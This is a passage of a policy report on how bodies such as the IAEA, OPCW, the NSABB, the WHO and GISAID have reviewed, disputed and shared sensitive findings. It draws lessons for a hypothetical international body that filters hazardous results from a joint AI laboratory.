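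The agency's staff collected genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents, as VOA reported. They also questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal, and outside experts agreed with the agency's conclusion. The documents contained some crude errors, including one involving a man who had not been Niger's foreign minister for 14 years, according to CNN (2003). An IAEA official told The New Yorker's *Who Lied to Whom?* (2003) that somebody had taken old letterheads and signatures, "and cut and pasted".

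A summary saying that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq would have left out the signs of forgery in the letterhead, the signature and the name of a minister who was no longer in office. The CIA had a similar problem. In early February it received translations of the documents from the State Department. Nobody had intended to conceal anything, but according to the memo, the translators had not carried over the errors of format and grammar that would have pointed to forgery.

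By 11 March the CIA no longer disputed the finding. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) states that the United States had voiced concern about the documents when it supplied them. An American intelligence official told CNN that the documents had gone to the IAEA within days of their arrival. That account is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's months of requests for the documents and with the fact that the American embassy in Rome had obtained copies in October 2002.

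Exposing the forged contract did not prove that Iraq had never tried to buy uranium, and the American briefing had mentioned two streams of reporting. ElBaradei's wider conclusion also rested on inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* records that he told the Council his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The exposure did not stop the invasion, which began less than two weeks after he spoke.

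Most governments on the Council had not examined the Niger documents. They learned the truth because the United States had given the originals to a second body with its own experts and no stake in the answer. An excluded state could benefit a good deal from a similar arrangement for AI findings without holding the dangerous material. But the United States chose when to hand over the documents, and a filtering body with the same freedom could wait until the second body's assessment no longer mattered.

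### The dispute over Douma

In the Niger case an inspectorate overturned a government's claim, but in Syria staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, accused their own organisation of concealment. On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive against Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, dozens of people died in an apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay on its roof, and another was found on a bed in a nearby building. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels had staged the scene. A week later, before any OPCW inspector had reached the buildings, three of the organisation's most influential members, the United States, Britain and France, bombed Syrian government sites on the conclusion that the government had used chemical weapons.

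In its final report of 1 March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to name a culprit. Papers leaked later that year showed that at least two inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had reached its finding on chemical use.

Ian Henderson, an engineer, judged in a written assessment that someone had more probably placed the two cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft an interim report, complained in June 2018 that an edited version "misrepresents the facts". He argued that the editors had overstated the evidence for chlorine, since the inspectors had found only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which can have other sources. According to the minutes of a meeting that month, toxicologists had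 told the team that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. One dissenter told the journalist Jonathan Steele that three American officials had come to OPCW headquarters and pressed the team to accept that Syria had carried out a gas attack.

The OPCW published a more cautious interim report in July 2018, after Whelan's complaint. Its main response to the leaks came in February 2020, when its director-general, Fernando Arias, presented the results of an inquiry by outside investigators into breaches of confidentiality. According to Arias, Henderson had never belonged to the fact-finding mission and had played a minor supporting role. Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias said both men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The mission had consulted three outside experts, who worked separately and concluded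 that the damage was consistent with falling cylinders. Henderson rejected Arias's account of his role and pointed out that he had inspected the cylinders in Douma.

Whelan could not have weighed evidence that the mission gathered after he left in August, which seriously limits his criticism of the final report. But his departure has no bearing on what toxicologists said in June. The OPCW argued that Henderson's assessment dealt with who was responsible, a question outside the mission's mandate. This argument is unconvincing, because the case that anyone had used chlorine as a weapon would have been much weaker if somebody had carried the cylinders into place. Outsiders could not properly compare the engineering work, because the OPCW published neither the three experts' names nor their full reports.

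A separate OPCW team, with the power to assign blame, reported on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that the chlorine had killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The team considered 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, some of them sent to outside laboratories. It also examined the theory that the attack was staged, commissioned new modelling of the impacts and the spread of gas, and found that the evidence did not support the theory. Syria would not let the team visit, so the team relied partly on evidence that the first mission had collected. Syria and Russia rejected the result.

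After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers who had treated victims from Douma told the news agency AFP that the authorities had pressured them into denying the attack. Their accounts undermine testimony that Syria and Russia had used to support the claim that the attack was staged, although the accounts do not identify a helicopter.

On the published evidence, the 2023 finding is much more likely to be right than Henderson's explanation, but that doesn't clear the OPCW of mishandling his dissent. In a February 2019 email later published by WikiLeaks, a senior official told staff to take Henderson's assessment out of the organisation's archive and "remove all traces" of its delivery there. The OPCW maintained that Henderson had prepared the paper outside the mission's authorised work. Even if that is true, anyone who learns from a leak that managers tried to erase one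 document will wonder whether they erased others.

### How to record dissent

Outsiders found the Douma dissent hard to weigh partly because they did not know how many inspectors had agreed with the official conclusion. As an invented example, suppose twenty inspectors examine the evidence, the official conclusion is correct, and each inspector independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that at least one dissents is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and the chance that at least two dissent is about 61%. Since any dissenter can leak, outsiders should almost expect a leak from one or two inspectors even when the investigation is sound. Ten dissenters out of twenty would be very unlikely under the same assumptions. Real inspectors who share an office do not judge independently, but a filtering body that published the number of dissenters and the total number of inspectors would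 at least let outsiders make this comparison.

Counting the inspectors on each side is not enough, because one inspector with the right measurement can be correct when nineteen are wrong. An outsider also needs to know what the dissenter examined and when. Henderson and the OPCW publicly disagreed about whether he had belonged to the team that investigated Douma. A dated statement of his role, signed by him and the team leader before the dispute became public, could have settled this.

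A written dissent should go into an archive from which no manager can remove it. The body should answer its substance in writing and publish the dissent and the answer with the main report, redacting all three by the same rules. If the body removes engineering details from the dissent but leaves them in the main report, readers will think the dissenter had none.

Where a dissent is printed also affects whether readers see it. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the State Department's analysts called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious", but the editors printed this some sixty pages away from the main passage on uranium. A senator who read only that passage would have missed the one warning that the IAEA later proved right. In the public version of the estimate, the agencies acknowledged that some specialists disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes,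 but did not name their department. Readers therefore could not know that these specialists included the government's own experts on uranium enrichment, at the Department of Energy.

Publishing dissent carries risks. Russia used the Douma papers at the United Nations to attack the OPCW. A government seeking to discredit a finding could also bribe or threaten one inspector into objecting. Inspectors from authoritarian countries may be safer if the body publishes their roles and qualifications instead of their names.

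Dissent over a dangerous AI finding may itself be hazardous. A reviewer who believes the joint laboratory should release the virus method would probably have to discuss the method's steps to explain why. The office could still tell all thirty governments that four of its twenty reviewers, including three virologists, opposed withholding the method because a countermeasure already existed. A health ministry could then ask the office about the countermeasure without learning how to make the virus.

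## Closed peer review of nuclear weapons and bird flu research

Scientists usually catch one another's mistakes by reading each other's papers, but very few people are allowed to read a warhead design or instructions for making a virus more contagious. The United States has reviewed both kinds of work in secret. At its nuclear weapons laboratories, rival designers with full access check each other's secret work, and the system seems to work well. The US advisory board on dangerous biological research reviewed two unpublished papers on bird flu in 2011 and reversed its advice in March 2012. A board member then accused officials of arranging the reversal.

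### Rival laboratories with separate models

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992, so scientists at the two laboratories now use old test results, smaller experiments and computer simulations to judge whether an ageing warhead would still work. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the other parts, such as the firing systems, and can still test most of them.

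At first, nuclear weapons designers mainly asked colleagues in their own laboratory to review their work. Reviews between laboratories became much more common after Livermore's first three tests failed, according to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016).

The present system dates from 2008. A Livermore team makes its own assessment of each warhead that Los Alamos looks after, such as the W76 carried by submarines, and Los Alamos does the same for Livermore's warheads. The reviewing team builds its own computer model of the weapon and simulates whether it would meet the military's requirements. The two laboratories use different codes and different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure, so matching results give both more reason to trust them. When the results differ, the teams have to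 find out why, as the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains.

An internal panel can't offer the same assurance, even if its members are just as able and honest. Colleagues who check a result with the same model will repeat that model's errors, much as governments that rely on the same few virologists tend to make the same mistakes. A rival's separate model may also be wrong, but probably in a different way, and the disagreement would reveal an error. A rival team also has its own reputation to protect, and its members don't depend on the laboratory under review for promotion.

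*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes what happens to the results at Los Alamos. The Livermore teams give preliminary reports to the technical staff in April and brief the director in August. By the end of September, the director must send a letter on the state of the weapons to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and to the council that oversees the stockpile. By law, the letter must summarise the findings of the Livermore teams and of a "red team" from all three laboratories that challenges the official assessment. The letter later goes to the president and Congress.

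The law makes it hard for a director to suppress a rival's criticism. But the director still writes the summary, and the Livermore teams do not deliver their full written reports until December, after the letter has gone out.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the system at Congress's request. In their 2015 study, they called peer review at the three laboratories "healthy and robust". Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal.

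Some of the best examples of peer review involved outsiders. Sandia's own reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety system, but a reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories adopted. The National Academies concluded that a panel of only insiders may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses.

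Reviews rarely led to major changes. The committee thought this was partly because the designers were good, and partly because they found many of their own mistakes while preparing to face experts. It looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear cases. But the United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, so a flaw that both laboratories missed could still be in the stockpile.

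The committee also relayed a concern that the laboratories were becoming too alike. Staff move between them, and officials have encouraged the laboratories to share codes and methods. Two laboratories that adopted the same model would share its errors, however many reviews they held. The committee recommended that they keep separate methods, even though this costs more.

Rivals also need the right incentives. No funding depends on the outcome of the annual assessments, and former directors told the committee that the process works because nobody wins or loses. But in a contest in the 2000s to design a new warhead, each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by the officials who would choose between them. The criticism improved both designs, but the committee found that the resentment it caused had lasted until 2015.

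The Academies' study itself went through a closed review. At the 2016 hearing, Congressman Jim Cooper asked whether the study's reviewers had agreed with it. Paul Peercy, the committee's co-chair, said some had not fully supported its conclusions, though the other co-chair, Jill Dahlburg, believed the final text had accommodated all their comments. Cooper asked to see the comments, but the Academies keep them confidential, so he did not find out what those reviewers had disagreed with.

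### The X-ray laser dispute

In the 1980s, the Livermore laboratory was working on a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at missiles. In December 1984 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief American arms negotiator, that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, drafted a letter to Nitze calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Livermore's director preferred that Woodruff not send it, and he didn't. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, described the episode in *Accuracy of Statements Concerning DOE's X-Ray Laser Research Program* (1988).

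The evidence of suppression is mixed. Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours and went through Teller's letter in detail. The GAO also found that Woodruff and other managers had made statements similar to most of the Teller statements he objected to, and that Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. But Woodruff left Nitze no written correction because Livermore's director had discouraged one, and Livermore stood to gain from the programme.

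People without access to the secrets could not settle such arguments. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported a design flaw in an instrument that measured the laser's performance. The GAO investigated and agreed with the Department of Energy that there was no such flaw, although some measurements had been inaccurate. The GAO wrote in its *Evaluation of DOE's Answers to Questions on X-Ray Laser Experiment* (1986) that it "cannot explain the basis for our conclusion in this unclassified document". A sceptical reader had to decide how far to trust the GAO, much as an excluded state would have to decide how far to trust a filtering body's auditor.

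Los Alamos and Livermore also serve the same government. Livermore can tell Washington whether a Los Alamos warhead is likely to work, but its endorsement would not reassure Russia, because both laboratories want Russia to believe that American warheads work. Neither laboratory decides what other countries should know. An excluded state would need a second reviewer with no stake in the answer, like the IAEA when it examined the Niger documents.

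### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu somewhat as humans do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to Nature.

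Kawaoka's team had combined an H5N1 protein with genes from H1N1, another flu virus, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Fouchier's paper was more worrying because his team had altered H5N1 itself.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish. The board unanimously recommended releasing the general conclusions without the methods or other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and announced this on 20 December 2011. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called their recommendation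 unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that the possible harm from publishing in full exceeded the benefits.

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and reached the opposite conclusion, preferring full publication on public health grounds once the authorities had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. Knowing the mutations could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and might help with vaccines. Some participants also doubted that redaction would give much protection, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

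The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, along with new data and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific revision.

The members disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would allow someone to do. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper could soon help someone cause harm. The majority also expected the data to improve surveillance, but the minority replied that the mutations might not match those that arise in nature and that existing surveillance was too slow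 to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

Kawaoka credited the reversal to a better understanding of the work's public health value, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The researchers had explained that viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread as his hybrid did.

The 18 voting members disagreed even though they all had access to the same papers, so a filtering body should not expect full access to produce agreement. The board published the vote and both sides' reasons in one document, so a health ministry that had not read Fouchier's paper could see that a third of the board considered it dangerous, and why. The OPCW gave outsiders much less information when its inspectors disagreed about Douma.

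### The failed plan for need-to-know distribution

The plan for the redacted papers was to publish the conclusions and have the government give the full details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. The government started work on a way to share the details in December 2011, but had nothing ready when the board met again in March.

Participants at the WHO meeting concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricting access to the details in time for these two papers, though the world might need one later. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, which organisation would control access, how to send the details securely, and how to stop them from being passed on by recipients in many countries with different laws.

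The group with a legitimate need for the withheld details was also very large. A technician testing dead chickens in a provincial laboratory has to know which mutations to look for, and the board wanted to withhold the list of mutations. If the system included every such laboratory, the details would probably leak, but if it included only a few national institutes, the people most likely to meet a dangerous strain first would not recognise it.

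The plan also risked offending the countries that had made the research possible. Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, which had earlier refused to share samples in a dispute over who benefited from them. Under the redaction, Indonesian officials might have had to ask Washington for permission to read what Dutch scientists had learned from an Indonesian virus. In a statement on 30 December 2011 that did not name Indonesia, the WHO noted that countries had just agreed, after years of negotiation, to put sharing viruses and their benefits on an equal footing. It warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine that agreement.

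The NSABB's majority feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less. The practical loss to Indonesia is harder to estimate. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would change little in affected countries without major new resources. Even if they were right, Indonesia could not have judged this for itself without seeing the details.

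All 18 members, including the minority, still called in March for a secure way to share sensitive findings. In April the NIH said it was continuing to work on one. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that discussions had by then led to the conclusion that nobody could develop such a system quickly, if at all. The United States was trying to build it in a few months, after the findings existed. A filtering body for AI could agree on recipients and rules beforehand, but it would face the same choice between a recipient list too long to keep the findings secret and one too short to be useful.

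### Osterholm's complaint

Two weeks after the second vote, journalists obtained a letter from Osterholm to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government. Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought officials wanted a way out of a dilemma more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

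The fullest account is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by CIDRAP, Osterholm's own centre. Maher reported the charge independently for Nature in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He said nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken and nobody had presented data on whether the mutations would help make vaccines. He called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard, partly because it ignored the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper,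 said the letter made "very valid points".

Patterson replied on 25 April that "there was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee", according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She said her office had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and had no record of Osterholm commenting on it or suggesting whom to invite. She wrote that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance, and that the board's members were impartial experts. Many members had told her the security briefing was "thorough and helpful".

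Outsiders could check some of the disputed facts, such as who spoke and when the agenda went out. Patterson's reply on those points is fairly strong, though a WHO official in Geneva is not quite the frontline expert Osterholm had in mind. Outsiders could not judge the security briefing, because it was classified and Patterson was not allowed to discuss its details.

The reversal also has an innocent explanation, which is that the board was reviewing revised papers and new data. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, though he and every other member had wanted to redact it a few months earlier. The government had also accepted the board's first recommendation, so it had not pushed for publication from the start.

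Still, the NIH had paid for the research under review, and its staff set the agenda for the meeting that would decide what happened to it. Osterholm's remedy was to bring in experts with no stake in the outcome. A filtering body would also benefit if someone other than the laboratory's management chose the witnesses. Even honest reviewers who read the full virus method can misjudge it if they hear only from experts who want to publish it, or only from those who want to withhold it.

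Nature published Kawaoka's paper at the beginning of May 2012, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### American policy in 2026

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments before the NSABB saw the papers. The board argued that reviewers should look for such risks early in a project, and a policy issued that March required federal agencies to regularly review research with certain dangerous pathogens.

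The current policy, the *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, goes much further. The NIH announced it on 28 July 2026, and the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the government's first explicit ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new abilities (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

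The policy ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). These include work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, so the government would probably refuse to fund the 2011 ferret experiments today. The policy seems to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules applied only to those on particular lists. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will assess doubtful projects, which would remove the conflict of interest the NIH had in 2012. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life science funding for up to five years. Controls on privately funded research would need a new law.

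Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, and even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said it could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The government paused 40 projects in 2025, and they remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had 120 days, until about late November, to publish detailed guidance.

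Refusing to fund an experiment avoids the problem of whom to tell about the results, but only if someone can roughly predict them. Reviewers can do so when a virologist applies for money to make bird flu more contagious. But an AI model searching for better gene therapies could find the virus method without anyone having proposed to look for it, and the review office would then have to decide what to release.

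## Disputes over sharing virus samples and sequences

A body that collects findings from many countries depends on those countries to keep sending them. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO-coordinated laboratories that track flu worldwide, because it objected to how others were using the samples. Countries took more than four years to agree on new rules. By the time of Covid-19, they were arguing mainly about genetic sequences, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether data was missing because of a cover-up or because a message had gone unanswered.

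### A closed database for bird flu

A virus's genetic sequence is the order of the chemical letters in its genes. Scientists compare sequences to work out where a virus came from and whether it is adapting to people. In early 2006 the WHO supported a password-protected database of H5N1 sequences at Los Alamos, a laboratory that also designs nuclear warheads. *Scientists ponder bird flu findings* (2006) reported that the database held about 2,300 sequences, a third of all those known.

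Only researchers who had contributed data could access the password-protected sequences. Boston University's *For science or the scientist* explains that scientists wanted credit for discoveries from their own data, and that many feared what bioterrorists might do with it. The WHO also considered that the sequences belonged to the countries that had supplied them. Of these reasons, only the fear of bioterrorism concerned an information hazard. Because the same password restricted access for all three reasons, a scientist without it could not tell whether the data was being withheld to protect the public or to protect another researcher's chance to publish.

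Ilaria Capua, a virologist at an Italian animal health institute, refused to join the group. On 16 February 2006 she published H5N1 sequences from Nigeria and Italy in GenBank, a public database run by the NIH, and urged 50 colleagues to do the same, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). WOAH and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization backed her (Effect Measure, *Let's see the sequences*, 2006). But Capua could release only her own data, and the rest of the restricted database stayed closed.

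Later that year the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted about 650 flu sequences and called on Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and China to do the same. According to Fierce Biotech's *CDC posts virus sequences in campaign for access*, the American sequences came only from seasonal and animal viruses found in the United States. The CDC was asking the Asian countries for more valuable sequences, those of a virus that was killing people. Some of those countries resented the idea that private drug developers would use the data.

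### Indonesia stops sending samples

In 2006, countries sent their flu samples to four WHO centres, in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta. Any company could get samples for free to develop vaccines, but only rich countries offered a market for the vaccines, as a spokesperson acknowledged in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007).

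Late that year, a journalist confirmed to Indonesian officials that a company in Australia planned to make a vaccine from one of the viruses Indonesia had given the WHO's network. The officials considered this a breach of the WHO's March 2005 guidance, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*. Indonesia, which had more human cases and deaths from H5N1 than any other country, then stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that countries had no control over how others used their viruses. "We will not share our virus sample, without a change in the rules," she told reporters, according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia wants legal pact on sharing H5N1 samples*.

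David Heymann, a senior WHO official, replied that Indonesia was "putting the public health security of the whole world at risk", according to CIDRAP's *WHO* (2007). Researchers needed current samples to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. Indonesian officials argued that the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks, did not "literally or specifically" require countries to share samples. Under the old arrangement, Indonesia would have supplied the virus and then queued for a vaccine it might not have been able to afford.

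Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples was an effective sanction because nobody else could supply enough of them. A state that pays a thirtieth of the joint AI laboratory's budget has much less power, since the other 29 could cover its share by paying about 3% more each. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position, because only a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced AI chips.

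A supplier also has to know that it has a grievance. Indonesia learned of the Australian vaccine from a journalist. If it hadn't, the WHO's network might have gone on sharing Indonesia's viruses for years. An excluded state that doesn't know what the review office has withheld may never find a reason to stop paying.

### The 2011 flu framework

In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic. National laboratories are to send samples promptly to the WHO's network and agree that the network may pass them on. The network's laboratories record each transfer in a tracking system, so a country can see where its virus has gone. They are not supposed to seek patents on the samples.

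A company outside the network must sign a contract with the WHO before it receives a sample. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it, reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. If a company chose the first two and made 300 million doses, the WHO would get at least 30 million free and could buy at least another 30 million. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when countries agreed the framework.

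The WHO negotiates the contracts, runs the tracking system, and distributes donated products according to need. It also spends the companies' money, largely on helping poorer countries detect and respond to flu. An advisory group of 18 experts reviews this work. The contracts are legally binding, although the framework is not a treaty.

Indonesia got a claim on the benefits from its viruses and a way to see who had received the samples. This met much of its complaint, although it did not get a veto over each use. But the contracts apply to physical samples, so a company that can build a vaccine from a published sequence may never have to sign one.

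### GISAID

Capua's protest also led to a new database. She worked with Peter Bogner, who ran a company in California, and in 2006 they and other scientists announced GISAID, an initiative for sharing bird flu data, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists launch effort to share avian flu data*. Its flu database opened in 2008. Scientists can use it without contributing anything, but they must identify themselves and credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and they may not pass the sequences on.

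GISAID argues that public archives such as GenBank let people take data anonymously and don't protect the suppliers' rights. Many suppliers evidently agreed, since by GISAID's count the average country has shared about 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. In February 2021, when GISAID held more than 450,000 coronavirus sequences, the WHO's chief scientist called it a "game-changer" (Van Noorden, 2021, *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*). The same article quoted Rolf Apweiler, whose institute hosts a more open database, as arguing that GISAID's ban on resharing was slowing research into new variants.

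GISAID is a private organisation, and few people outside it know how it works. It fought over ownership of the original flu database with the Swiss institute that built it. The German government hosted GISAID's platform for free for 11 years, but in June 2021 GISAID moved to a host it has not named, according to *The ‘invented persona’ behind a key pandemic database*.

That detail comes from *Control issues* (2023), an investigation by the journal Science, which also reported that GISAID had not made clear how much money it received, from whom, or how it spent it. Members of its two advisory groups said the groups rarely met. Science also found that Bogner had a conviction for securities fraud from his early twenties and appeared to have exaggerated or invented parts of his CV. A decades-old conviction is weak evidence of how someone runs a database. The finding about the advisory groups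 is more serious, because those groups were the obvious place to take a complaint. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that it was hard to trust an entity that acted in "secretive and punitive" ways.

GISAID has responded to complaints about arbitrary treatment by saying that its access agreement "applies to all users equally" and that a professional compliance team enforces it. GISAID also promised its suppliers some enforcement, and a country that fears losing control of its data may be reassured when GISAID cuts off a user who has broken the terms. But neither suppliers nor users can check whether GISAID treats similar cases alike.

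Users had new reason to complain in 2025, when GISAID ended the data feed behind public coronavirus analyses by Nextstrain, a project that maps how viruses evolve. Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) lists two other public trackers that had lost support or stopped updating. GISAID accused Nextstrain of breaking its terms, partly by posting details about the sequences online and letting visitors download data from its global family tree of the virus. Nextstrain (2025) called much of this a misrepresentation and said that one website in the dispute had been open only to members of the WHO's flu network.

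Nextstrain continued its other analyses with GenBank data, which cover fewer regions because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. This makes it hard for users to leave GISAID. In January 2026 GISAID accused the operator of another dashboard of breaking a promise to display only aggregate data. The agreement, which GISAID (2026) quotes, also forbids displaying anything from which others could reconstruct the original sequences.

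People who track coronavirus variants still relied on GISAID in November 2026. *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026) used 19,109 of its genomes from the previous few months. An open-source alternative, Pathoplexus (2026), covers Ebola, measles, mpox and other viruses, but its September list did not include flu or SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. The WHO's members could negotiate new rules after Indonesia's protest, but countries that dislike GISAID's rules have no comparable vote, so their main option is to submit their data elsewhere.

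### The first coronavirus genomes

On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish information about the new coronavirus without permission. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by 5 January. Zhang Yongzhen, whose team in Shanghai had one of the sequences, let his Australia-based colleague Edward Holmes post it on a public website on 11 January. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

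Chinese government laboratories released their own sequences through GISAID, but the date is disputed. GISAID's database gives 10 January, while Quartz found no other online trace of that submission before 12 January, the day the WHO recorded receiving the genome from China. In its defence, GISAID has produced a screenshot of messages with the WHO. If the earlier date is right, official channels worked before Zhang's unauthorised release.

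Whichever date is correct, China held back the genome for several days while the virus was spreading. Given the order of 3 January, ordinary slowness is unlikely to explain the whole delay. Under the International Health Regulations, countries should send the WHO laboratory results where possible, so this case comes close to concealment. Chinese officials maintain that they shared information openly and promptly.

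An even earlier sequence reached the United States on 28 December 2019, when Lili Ren, a virologist at a government institute in Beijing, submitted it to GenBank. The staff checked whether new submissions were technically complete, not whether they mattered for public health. On 31 December they asked Ren for missing technical details. They got no reply, and on 16 January they removed the submission from the queue. By then GenBank had published a nearly identical sequence from someone else. The public learned about Ren's submission only in January 2024, when a US congressional committee released letters about it.

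On the American side this was a procedural failure. GenBank had the genome two weeks before it became public, and apparently nobody there realised what it was. Public evidence doesn't show why Ren didn't reply. She may have been busy with the outbreak, or the order of 3 January may have stopped her.

The lost time could have been useful, since Moderna and the NIH settled on their vaccine's genetic sequence within two days of Holmes's post. The joint AI laboratory could make the same mistake without bad intent. If its models produce thousands of results a day, the virus method might wait in a queue because a form is incomplete, and the thirty governments would know no more about it than if the review office had hidden it.

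### The Huanan market data

In early 2020 the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention took swabs at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Scientists outside China found some of the genetic data from the swabs on GISAID on 4 March 2023, according to Health Policy Watch's *Drama in quest for COVID origins*. The Chinese team had apparently posted the data to support a preprint. The scientists found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch SARS-CoV-2, in swabs that had tested positive for the virus. After they contacted the Chinese team, the data disappeared from GISAID.

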